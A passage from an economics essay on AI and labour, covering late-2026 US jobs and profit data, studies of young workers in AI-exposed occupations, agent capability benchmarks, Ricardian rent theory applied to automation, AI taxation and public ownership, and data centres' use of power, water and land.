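Baker also sees signs that pay is picking up. Between the three months to August and the three months to November, wages rose at an annual rate of 3.6% overall, 4.4% for workers who aren't supervisors and 5.5% for restaurant staff. These figures are erratic, as he says, but they fit a shortage of low-paid workers better than a general fall in demand for labour.

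### Why profits can jump before anyone loses a job

Corporate profits rose by 22.8% over the year to June, the fastest rise since late 2021 (Batten, 2026: *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*). They rose by another $206bn at an annual rate in the next quarter (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026: *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*).

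Higher profits could come from an investment boom as well as from wages that AI has saved, because of how companies keep their accounts. Suppose a company pays $10bn for AI chips that will last five years and cost the seller $4bn to make. The seller books a profit of $6bn this year, while the buyer deducts only a fifth of the price, or $2bn. Total profits rise by $4bn, even if the chips have not yet saved any wages. Investment drove much of the acceleration in GDP growth between July and September, and some of it was presumably spending on data centres.

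Higher oil prices also add to oil companies' profits. The source of the profits matters for workers. Profits from an investment boom shrink when spending slows and buyers are still writing off their equipment, but profits from replacing staff would last as long as the machines were cheaper than people.

### Industries most exposed to AI

Job losses are easier to connect with AI if they are concentrated where AI is most useful. Baker looked at four such sectors. Over the year to November:

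- Insurance companies cut 77,200 jobs, or 2.6%.
- The film industry cut 15,900, or 4.9%.
- Publishing, which in American statistics includes software publishers, cut 14,500, or 1.6%.
- Professional, scientific and technical firms added 103,600, or 1.0%.

The gains in the last group almost cancel the losses in the other three. Baker thinks AI is a plausible cause of the losses in insurance, but mergers have also reduced jobs in film and publishing. The Economist found in May that America employed more people than ever in industries exposed to AI, such as law.

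An industry's total employment can hide a change in whom it employs. A law firm that stops hiring trainees and takes on more experienced lawyers may still employ the same number of people. The unemployment rate for graduates is not much help either. It fell to 2.4% in November, the lowest since January 2025, but it covers only people aged 25 and over, so it misses most new graduates.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

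The best-known study of this problem is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published in August 2025. They used monthly records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared how employment changed for different age groups after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

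Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work for them, and was not evident where they mostly use it as an aid. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

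The main dispute is over timing. ChatGPT appeared just as interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were ending a hiring spree, so firms might have stopped recruiting young programmers anyway. The Economist points out that American graduates were struggling before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. This accounts for the possibility that the firms hiring young programmers were simply shrinking, but not that they had hired too many junior programmers in particular. Such overhiring is a weaker explanation for the similar fall in customer service, and for the difference between jobs AI takes over and jobs it assists. AI probably caused some of the 13%, though nobody can say how much.

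Even if AI caused the entire 13% fall, the effect on national employment would be small. Perhaps two or three million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the fall amounts to around 300,000 jobs, or 0.2% of the total. Other causes change employment by much more than that every year, but the loss would be serious for the people who couldn't start a career.

A Danish study from the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found that chatbots had made no detectable difference to either, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

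The American and Danish results can both be right, because a firm can use AI instead of recruiting a beginner without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. But both studies cover the chatbots of 2023 to mid-2025, which answered questions and drafted text, while later systems can carry out whole projects.

### How much paid work can AI do?

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure this directly. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the agents' work is at least as good as the freelancers'. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

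METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, using harder tasks, METR estimated that it was up to 27 hours for public models and doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time work by about September 2027.

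Neither measure shows how much work firms have handed over. A simple calculation shows why ability can grow for some time with no effect on employment. Suppose a firm gives each project to an AI agent first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. Let *p* be the chance that the agent succeeds, *H* the freelancer's fee, *A* the cost of running the agent and *C* the cost of checking. Then:

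average cost per project = *A* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Trying the agent first saves money only if *pH* is greater than *A* + *C*, where *p* is the agent's success rate, *H* is the freelancer's fee, *A* is the cost of the agent and *C* is the cost of checking its work. If the freelancer charges $1,000, the agent costs $50 and checking costs $150, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time to be worth trying. The average project, including the freelancer's fee when the agent fails, would cost $1,175 at a 2.5% success rate, $990 at 21% and $787 at 41.3%. The improvement from 2.5% to 20% would therefore have had no effect on the freelancers' work, while a further rise to 40% would cut the client's bill by a fifth.

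The costs are invented, and in medicine or law a mistake the check misses could cost far more than $150. But any plausible costs produce a threshold, and for many kinds of project the best models can only have passed it in the past year. The latest productivity figures end in September, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so they could hardly reflect the effects of a model like that.

Passing the threshold may not let firms save on staff right away, because most jobs aren't a series of separate projects. An employee also knows which client is difficult, who has to approve a change and what the last attempt got wrong. Because tasks are linked in this way, firms may have to reorganise whole departments first, and managers tend to put that off.

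### Faster than steam

Past technologies took decades to get through this stage. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, Britain had 160,000 horsepower of steam, or roughly one horsepower for every 50 or 60 workers. According to The Economist, American inventors had developed a recognisable tractor by the early twentieth century, but tractors took generations to shrink the farm workforce.

AI has reached workers far more quickly than steam power did. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of Danish workers, two years after ChatGPT's launch, 47% of those in exposed occupations had used a chatbot where the employer didn't encourage it, and 83% where the employer did. A mill owner who wanted steam had to buy an engine, find coal and often put up a building, whereas an office worker already had the computer. The number of users exaggerates the speed, though, because those who used chatbots saved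 only 3% of their time.

The Economist is relaxed about AI largely because technology has always spread slowly. If AI spreads faster than steam did, the British record is much less reassuring. But fast change need not hurt workers. In the mid-twentieth century, American jobs at times shifted between industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, and wages rose strongly.

### Which warning signs have appeared?

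The Economist's list of signs that AI was breaking the historical pattern can now be set against the figures for late 2026.

| Warning sign | Latest American evidence | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person growing faster than 2.5% a year | About 2% over the past year | No |
| Weak real wages | Between −0.7% and +0.7% over a year | Yes |
| Jump in corporate profits | Up 22.8% over the year to June | Yes |
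| Job losses in many industries at once | More industries adding jobs than cutting them | No |

The first entry is an estimate. Nonfarm business output grew by 2.6% over the year to September, and the population aged 16 and over is growing by about 0.6% a year. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, which would be far above Gordon's 2.5% limit if it lasted. But that limit is an average over long periods, and America has often beaten it for a year or two while recovering from a recession. Several years of faster growth would be needed to show that something new was happening.

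The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an index of how widely hiring is spread across 250 private industries. A reading above 50 means more industries are adding workers than cutting them. The index was 57.6 in October, up from 48.6 a year earlier, when the federal government had shut down.

Wages are weak and profits are high, which looks worrying, but the unusual growth that The Economist expected to accompany them hasn't appeared. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output should be rising quickly while their pay stagnated. Since it isn't, expensive oil and an investment boom explain the pattern at least as well. Profits also grew this fast in 2021, when AI can't have been the reason.

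The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks because, as The Economist itself notes, almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during recessions, when firms had to cut costs to survive. America's last recession was in 2020, before these systems existed, so firms have not yet had to choose between their staff and AI agents in a recession. Berger expects unemployment to keep falling into early 2027, but warns that tighter monetary policy may slow or reverse the recovery later that year.

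## If labour is no longer scarce, who receives the income?

Wages are high in rich countries because nearly everything people buy takes some human work, and there are only so many people to do it. If machines could do all of that work, more of the income would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land, electricity or advanced chips. Economists call this scarcity rent, meaning income an owner receives because something is in limited supply. They first developed the theory to explain the rent on land used to grow corn.

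### Ricardo's fields and George's machines

Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (an old measure of grain) for the same outlay on labour and equipment. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population needs the second grade too, a farmer keeps 90 quarters either by working a second-grade field free or by renting a first-grade one for ten, so owners of the best land can charge ten. When the third grade comes into use, they can charge twenty and owners of the second grade can charge ten.

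Rent therefore doesn't make corn expensive. The price has to cover costs on the worst field in use, which earns no rent, so corn would cost the same if landlords charged no rent. An invention that improved farming would hurt landlords at first. If the two better grades could now feed everyone, farmers would abandon the third, and the total rent on one field of each grade would fall from 30 quarters to 10. Ricardo expected rents to recover only after the population had grown.

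The American writer Henry George thought that labour-saving inventions raised rent even if the population never grew. He set out the argument in *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of his book *Progress and Poverty* (1879):

1. The worst land in use yields 20 for a given outlay, which just covers ordinary wages and interest and leaves no rent.
2. An invention cuts the labour and capital needed for any product by a tenth.
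3. People always want more than they have, so the workers and capital this frees go into producing more, which takes more land.
4. They spread to land that used to yield 18 and now yields 20. Workers there earn what they earned before, and competition for jobs keeps wages elsewhere at the same level.
5. Owners of better land collect the rest.

In *Progress and Poverty*, Henry George wrote that labourers had no more to gain from rising productivity than Cuban slaves had from rising sugar prices.

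Step 4 depends on how much decent land is left. George conceded that if there were enough land of grade 19 for everybody, workers and owners of capital would get half the gain, but he treated this as a complication. In practice it mattered a great deal, because coal replaced woodland, and railways and steamships brought in grain from the American prairies. In Crafts's figures, landowners' share of British income more than halved between 1770 and 1860. The economist Francis Walker, in *Henry George's Social Fallacies* (1883), answered George by citing the French economist Paul Leroy-Beaulieu, who thought pure land rent had already sunk to a minimum. George was closer to the truth about towns, where high rents took much of workers' extra pay.

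George then asked what would happen if inventions did away with the need for labour. He concluded that wages and interest would fall to nothing, "while rent would take everything", and that people without land would live on the owners' charity. This extreme case is more convincing than his account of his own century. Victorian landowners could not take the whole gain from machines because people still had to work them, which would no longer be true under full automation.

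### When machines compete with people for land

Suppose that 100 people live on 100 plots of land, and that output is the square root of the number of workers multiplied by the number of plots. Machines can do anything a person can do, so "workers" includes both. The wage is again what one more worker would add to output:

wage = ½ × √(plots / workers)

| Machines | Output | Wage | Total pay of the 100 people | Earnings of machines | Rent |
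|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 2,400 | 500 | 0.10 | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 495 | 500 |

If a person needs 0.2 units of output to stay alive, wages fall below subsistence once there are more than 525 machines. If a machine costs 0.05 to run and anyone can build one, people will keep building them until another would make no profit, which happens in the last row. After running costs, 505 units of output are left, or about five per person, compared with one before the machines. Landowners receive 500 of those units, and someone who lives on wages earns a tenth as much as before.

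In Restrepo's model, wages level off when compute is the only scarce input, but adding a fixed resource makes them fall. Epoch AI explains why they might not recover. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the survivors then had more land each, which raised wages. A machine needs only power and parts. If those cost less than a person's food, wages can stay below subsistence, because machines can still be run at that price.

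Better technology pushes wages back up. If inventions raised output tenfold from the same land and workers, the wage in the last row would return to 0.50. But machines would then be very profitable again, so owners would build more of them and the wage would start to fall. Wages hold up only while inventions outpace the building of machines. Epoch AI thinks inventions could stay ahead for many years, since AI would speed up research too, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

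### How much does land matter?

In the example, land receives half of all income, far more than it does today. The wage is inversely proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of land's share. If that share is 5% instead of 50%, a hundredfold increase in workers cuts the wage by about a fifth instead of nine tenths, and a millionfold increase only halves it.

The Stanford economist Philip Trammell thinks the squeeze from natural resources is weak for now. He also finds a mistake in the common argument that nobody would hire a person if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's valuable work, the power station's owner can charge a great deal for it, and a person can still earn what the work is worth. Pay falls only if there are so many robots that each worker, human or machine, has less to work with.

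Land's share of income might not stay at the estimated 5%. If chips and robots became almost free while land and power did not, and nothing could replace land and power, the owners of land and power would take a growing share and the squeeze would get worse. Trammell limits his claim to economies not too far from the present one, so he and Epoch AI disagree less about the mechanism than about how soon it would matter.

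Wages could fall even with unlimited land. In another of Trammell's examples, owners can put their capital into tools that people use or into robots that work without people. As robots improve, owners move money out of tools until both earn the same return. If tools account for a third of the cost of the work people do with them, the wage is proportional to *B* / √*A*, where *A* is the productivity of robots and *B* is how much each person can do. If robots become four times as productive, each person has to become twice as productive to earn the same wage. In this case the gains go to owners of capital, not to landowners in particular.

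The eventual level of wages is even harder to predict. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that wages would stagnate at a low level once machines could replace people perfectly. Trammell objects that this result depends on which features of today's economy one holds fixed, and that equally reasonable choices can give almost any answer. He reports that Korinek agrees the choice had no particular justification. In a joint survey of the research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would greatly reduce labour's share of income but could raise or lower wages, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources, and which kinds of technology improve fastest.

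### Better machines can also lower rents

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that cheap automated goods don't always make landowners richer. In this model people start with a fixed amount of general resources. They use some to produce automated goods and consume the rest directly, and they also bid for something in fixed supply, such as well-placed land. Then:

total rent = constant × (total resources − resources spent on automated goods)

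The constant measures how much people value the fixed good compared with the general resources they consume directly. The formula holds because people in the model buy automated goods first, then divide the rest of their spending between these two in fixed proportions. When they spend less on automated goods, they use part of the freed money to bid against one another for land.

Suppose total resources are 10 and the constant is 1. If people spend 6 on automated goods, rent is 4. If automation makes those goods so cheap that spending falls to 2, rent doubles to 8. If people instead respond to lower prices by buying so much more that spending rises to 8, rent falls to 2.

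The result therefore depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Say spending on automated goods starts at 6 and rent at 4, and the price of those goods halves. If people buy 50% more, spending falls to 4.5 and rent rises to 5.5. If they buy three times as much, spending rises to 9 and rent falls to 1. Households rarely buy extra washing machines when they get cheaper, but businesses have usually used far more computing as its price fell.

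The paper is theoretical and its numerical results come from simulated economies, so it shows what could happen but doesn't forecast. Work stays in the background, so the model can't show what happens to wages. Its automated goods also use none of the fixed resource, which explains much of the disagreement with George. In his account, making more of anything takes more land, so strong demand for machine-made goods pushes rents up, whereas in Song's basic model it pushes rents down by diverting money that people would otherwise have spent on land. AI services need sites and electricity, so a boom in AI could push rents up where data centres cluster, even if it drew household spending away from land elsewhere.

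Song also finds that owning a resource in fixed supply doesn't guarantee a rent. In one simulation, the stock of chips is fixed but technology keeps getting more out of it, and the chip owners' income falls from 64 to almost zero. In another, the machines reach a hard limit while users still want more, and the owners' income rises from 446 to 607. Companies that own today's scarce chips could therefore lose their advantage if software improves faster than demand grows.

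### Owning the machine that replaces you

In the same model, each person's use of the scarce good depends on their share of the scarce asset and their share of other purchasing power. With a constant of 1, the two shares count equally. Suppose one person has all the income and no land, and another has all the land and no income. Each uses half the land, because the landowner sells part of it to live. If a reform then divides the land equally, the person with the income uses three quarters of it and the former landowner uses one quarter.

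Land reform increased inequality here because land had made up for its owners' lack of income. More often the same people have both land and income, and spreading ownership then reduces inequality. Someone with neither gets nothing, however cheap other things become. Most people without property today have wages, so losing their wages would leave them with neither.

*Who owns the robots rules the world* (IZA World of Labor, 2015), by the Harvard economist Richard Freeman, uses a thought experiment to illustrate that automation's effect on a worker's income depends on who owns the robot. In it, a robot can do your job as well as you and earns what you earn. If you own it, you keep your income and have your days free. If someone else owns it, you have to look for other work at lower pay.

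Freeman's preferred answer is for employees to own part of the firms they work for, through trusts, share options or profit-sharing. He notes that firms with such schemes perform better than others on average. But employee ownership ties people's savings to the same company as their jobs. A firm that needs no employees also has nobody to give shares to, and the people it lays off first would have had the least time to collect them. Employee ownership could help during a gradual transition, but it would not be enough on its own under full automation.

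Trammell expects most people eventually to live on redistribution or on investments, even if those investments start small. Many would start with none. In 2022, the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances found that about four in ten American families owned no shares, even through a pension. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, adds that inheritance would matter far more after full automation than it does now, when people who start poor can at least sell their work.

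Ownership also affects how much an economy can gain. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, simulates households that save partly because they might lose their skills. In the simulation, automation lowers total consumption when low-paid work is highly exposed, retraining gets harder, old equipment quickly becomes obsolete and few households own the machines. It raises consumption when ownership is broader, productivity gains are larger and less old equipment is wasted. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. This is weak evidence about the effect of ownership alone, because the cases differ in several ways and many of the model's settings are assumptions.

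### Governments that live on rent

Governments can own scarce assets or tax them on everyone's behalf, which would solve the problem if they kept sharing the money. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare a future government funded by taxes from AI with oil-funded states, which can fund themselves without their citizens' work and so have less reason to listen to them.

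Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that elites have had a reason to accept reforms such as public education because production and armies have always needed large numbers of people. If machines could replace those people, elites would have a reason to undo the reforms and none to support a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

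Evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that they became less democratic as their resource income grew. Following the same country over time better separates the effect of oil from the country's earlier history, so the political "resource curse" looks weaker than people often assume.

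Rents can also pay for high living standards without giving people power. Qatar provides its citizens with free health care and well-paid government jobs but little say over who governs. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and receive little of the gas revenue. A state that shared AI's profits generously among its citizens could still give little to everyone else, including the people abroad who supply its machines.

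Alaska and Norway are the usual examples of sharing rents well. Alaska changed its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the fund has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend. But nothing guarantees the size of the payment. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could decide the amount. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

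Norway takes most of the profit from its oil through taxes and state ownership, invests it abroad through a sovereign wealth fund, and aims to spend only the fund's expected return of about 3% a year. This money pays for public services rather than cash payments to citizens. In late 2025 the fund, the largest of its kind in the world, was worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. Spending 3% of it provides about $10,000 a person each year, which is much less than a wage.

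Norway was a stable democracy that taxed its workers long before it found oil, and its government still depends on their taxes. Alaska's politicians answer to voters who mostly have jobs. Both show that a democracy can share rents fairly, but not what would happen if the government no longer needed its people to work.

Pensioners are a more encouraging comparison. Rich democracies pay large sums to people who have stopped working and cannot strike, partly because pensioners vote. But younger workers also support pensions because they expect to be old themselves, and owners of automated firms might never expect to need a basic income. Trammell points to another reason for optimism. Governments now limit taxes on high earners partly for fear that they will work less, but taxing a robot's owner more would not make the robot work less.

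### Taxes on AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that AI companies use for billing. The tax would be a percentage of the tokens' price. The customer's country would collect it, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue. Large cloud companies would check the number of tokens. Where they couldn't, the tax office would charge a standard rate for that type of model, an idea borrowed from oil taxation in Norway.

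They prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computation because it would raise the same amount even if a company found a way to write the same program with half the calculations. But that holds only if the tax is a fixed sum per token. In their own example it is a percentage of the price, so if competition led the company to pass on its savings and the price halved, tax revenue from the same work would also halve.

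A larger problem is that they would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, because taxing it would discourage investment. Yet part of their case is that governments tax workers more heavily than machines, which encourages firms to replace people. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, while someone using a chatbot at home would. If Americans spent $200 billion a year on AI for personal use, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, compared with federal revenue of more than $5 trillion. An ordinary sales tax would raise more, because it covers everything people buy, including goods that businesses made with AI.

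The tax would also be hard to enforce. Companies can run freely available models on their own computers, where no seller counts the tokens, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together and apply the tax only to large firms once AI brings transformative growth. This would protect new companies but leave little revenue for people who lose their jobs before then.

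Ricardo's theory suggests that rent is a better target for taxation. If rent doesn't raise the price of corn, then neither does a tax on rent, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. For this reason, George wanted governments to tax away nearly all the rent of land. Governments could do something similar with the scarce things that AI needs, for example by auctioning mining rights or connections to the electricity grid and keeping the proceeds. A high tax on chips would be different, because manufacturers would make fewer of them.

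Rent is hard to measure. Ricardo pointed out that what people call rent often includes payment for drains, fences and buildings, and a tax on that part would discourage people from building them. It is even harder to tell how much of an AI company's profit comes from its site and power supply, how much from its research, and how much from a lack of competition.

### Public shares and dividends

Public ownership of shares avoids some of this measurement, because a shareholder receives a portion of the profit wherever it comes from. A government could require AI companies to issue shares to a national fund, or buy a little of every large company, as Norway does. Buying widely is safer because an asset's income can disappear quickly, as Song's simulations of compute show, and a fund that owned only AI companies might miss the gains if they went to landowners or power suppliers. However, land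 and private firms are mostly outside the stock market, so even a broad fund would need taxes on rent alongside it.

A government that depends on AI profits also has a reason to protect them from competitors and from safety rules. A fund with independent managers and small holdings in many companies reduces this conflict of interest. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is one example, and it invests only abroad.

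Paying out the income as cash gives people the most choice, but some of it could go to landlords. In Song's model, moving money from one person to another raises the price of a good in fixed supply if the recipient would spend more of each extra pound on it than the giver would. A dividend for poor tenants in a city that builds no new homes could therefore push up their rents. Building more homes would let tenants keep more of the dividend, as would taxing land and adding the revenue to the dividend.

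## What resources and hidden work does AI rest on?

AI needs chips, sites and power stations, which are in limited supply, so their owners can make money from it. It also needs copper, water and a great deal of human work, and many of the people who supply these get very little in return. The claim that AI would move exploitation from labour to resources depends on how many such people there are, and on whether AI causes their hardship or only adds to it.

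### From the mine to the chip

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, contain a lot of copper in cables and transformers, and small amounts of rarer metals in electronics. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that by 2030 data centres would need an amount of copper equal to about 2% of world use at the time. They would also need about 11% of the gallium the world was using, a metal that goes into power electronics and comes almost entirely from China.

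Mining jobs range from good to terrible. At Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, big machines do most of the digging, and in 2024 the union settled a strike for a bonus of about $32,000 a worker. Around Rubaya in eastern Congo, people dig coltan, the ore of tantalum, by hand for a few dollars a day. Manufacturers use tantalum in the capacitors of many electronic devices. UN investigators reported in late 2024 that the M23 rebels who controlled the area were taking about $800,000 a month from the trade. The Vatican encyclical describes children crushing ore for rare earths, their bodies "scarred, injured and worn down so that computational flow may continue". The Congolese theologian Léocadie Lushombo, interviewed in the National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, has seen women and children come out of cobalt mines covered in toxic dust.

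AI accounts for only a small part of the demand for most of these metals. Most cobalt goes into batteries, mainly for cars and phones, and manufacturers used tantalum long before the AI boom. AI probably makes conditions in the Congolese mines somewhat worse, but it didn't cause them. The Chilean strike suggests that miners' pay depends less on which metal they mine than on whether they can afford to stop work.

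Making chips also takes electricity and water. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. According to an analysis described by James (2026) in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*, cooling data centres accounts for only about 4% of AI's water footprint, and chip factories and power stations account for the rest.

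### A small share of the country and a large share of the county

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, while the whole world used 28,600 TWh, according to its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres also store files and stream films, so AI's own share is smaller. But electricity use at data centres that focus on AI rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% at all data centres. The IEA expects data centres' total use to reach 950 TWh by 2030.

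*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates data centres' electricity use from shipments of computing equipment and estimates of how much power each kind of device draws. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843. In that forecast, data centres account for a third of the growth in American electricity use between 2024 and 2030. The largest uncertainty it tested is how much power AI servers will draw while answering users or waiting for the next question.

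| Use by data centres | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | all electricity use | 1.7% |
| US electricity, 2024 | 192 TWh | all electricity use | 4.7% |
| US electricity, 2030 (forecast) | 649 TWh | all electricity use | 11.8% |
| US water consumed on site each year | 17–19bn gallons | about 27,000bn gallons consumed by irrigation | under 0.1% |
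| US land, if each planned site took 1,000 acres | 3m acres | about 880m acres of farmland | 0.3% |

The water figure and the count of nearly 3,000 planned data centres come from *Water & Data Centers* (2026) by the Water Foundation, which campaigns for tighter rules. The irrigation figure is the US Geological Survey's estimate for 2015. The land figure is deliberately too high, because few sites are close to 1,000 acres.

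Data centres can take a much larger share of electricity and water near where they are built. They use more than a fifth of all electricity in Virginia (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*). A single campus in Indiana is associated with a rise in peak demand from 2.8 gigawatts to more than 7 (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*). In The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the town's water in 2021. The town released that figure only after a legal fight with a newspaper.

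Companies can save water by using more electricity, or save electricity by using more water. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give figures for both, counting the water that power stations consume:

- A data centre that evaporates water to cool itself consumes about 1.9 litres for each kilowatt-hour if it runs on wind power, and 4.1 litres if it runs on coal.
- A data centre cooled by air consumes 0.04 litres on wind power, 1.2 litres on gas and 2.2 litres on coal.

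The Water Foundation also cites an estimate that generating electricity for American data centres consumed 211bn gallons of water in 2023. That is about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, twice the figure for coal, so it probably includes a lot of evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Most of that water would have evaporated anyway. If gas plants had supplied all the power, they would have consumed about 54bn gallons.

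Water is a local problem because it is expensive to move from a wet state to a dry one. Two-thirds of data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, according to the Water Foundation. There are few official figures on how this affects particular rivers and aquifers because no federal agency collects them in one place, according to Trygve M. (2026) in *Analyst Notes*.

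The power supply can take far more land than the data centre itself. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid describe a 300-megawatt solar farm in Texas that covers 2,300 acres. At that density, a data centre drawing one gigawatt around the clock would need about 31,000 acres of panels, assuming they produce a quarter of their capacity on average. Solar farms for all American data centres in 2030 would cover about 2.3m acres. Gas plants need far less land but burn fuel. Developers of about a third of planned American data centres intend to generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

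### Do data centres raise household bills?

More demand usually raises prices, but electricity bills also pay for lines and power stations, whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100m a year, sells households 1bn kilowatt-hours, and spends 4 cents on fuel for each one. A data centre then asks for another 250m kilowatt-hours a year, and everyone pays the same price per kilowatt-hour.

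| Case | Fixed cost per unit | Fuel per unit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 10.0 cents | 4.0 cents | 14.0 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | 8.0 cents | 4.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| It needs new plant costing $60m a year | 12.8 cents | 4.5 cents | 17.3 cents |
| The utility builds the plant but the data centre never opens | 16.0 cents | 4.0 cents | 20.0 cents |

Actual price changes have been much smaller, and economists disagree about their direction. Watten and colleagues estimate that growth in data centres cut average household rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. States with cheap power attract data centres, so a simple comparison of states could wrongly credit data centres with lowering rates. To avoid this, the economists predicted where data centres would go from the length of highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. The method's weakness is that highways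 also attract warehouses and factories, which spread fixed costs in the same way. Two of the three economists work at EPRI, a research institute that the electricity industry funds.

Other studies find that data centres have raised electricity prices slightly. An MIT working paper estimates that they raised US household rates by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024 (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). Three researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania examined 385 data centres and found a rise of $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households, about 4% of the total increase from 2020 to 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports that factories and other industrial customers paid $5.40 more. The Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026)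 concludes that data centres mostly have not raised bills so far.

For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month at the average July 2026 price, these estimates range from a saving of about $10 a month to an added cost of about $3.40. Both are small compared with a monthly bill of about $165.

But past prices may be a poor guide, because at the end of 2024 the AI building boom was still early and the grid had spare capacity, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?* *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulates the wholesale markets where utilities buy electricity, and estimates that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025, and by 15% in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money was scarcity rent, paid to generators whose own costs had not risen. Rhodium Group, a research firm, says that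 proposed data centres are already raising prices in PJM, the power market that includes Virginia. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds that new power infrastructure lags about three years behind a county's first data centre, so some of the costs have yet to reach bills.

Technology companies have promised to pay for the upgrades they need, but Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that it is "all but impossible" to verify utilities' claims that other customers are not paying, because dividing shared costs among customers involves so much judgement. Averages also conceal differences between households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports a study that found a disproportionate burden on poorer rural households.

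### The people who label and moderate

Before a chatbot goes on sale, people write sample answers for it, rate its drafts and mark which texts are violent or abusive. AI companies mostly leave this work to contractors, many of which recruit in countries with high unemployment, such as Kenya and the Philippines. The National Catholic Register cites a 2024 report by the American television programme *60 Minutes* that described pay of $1.50 to $2 an hour and 20-hour shifts. Naftali Wambalo, a Kenyan with a mathematics degree, had to look at images of killings and child abuse, and later sued his employer.

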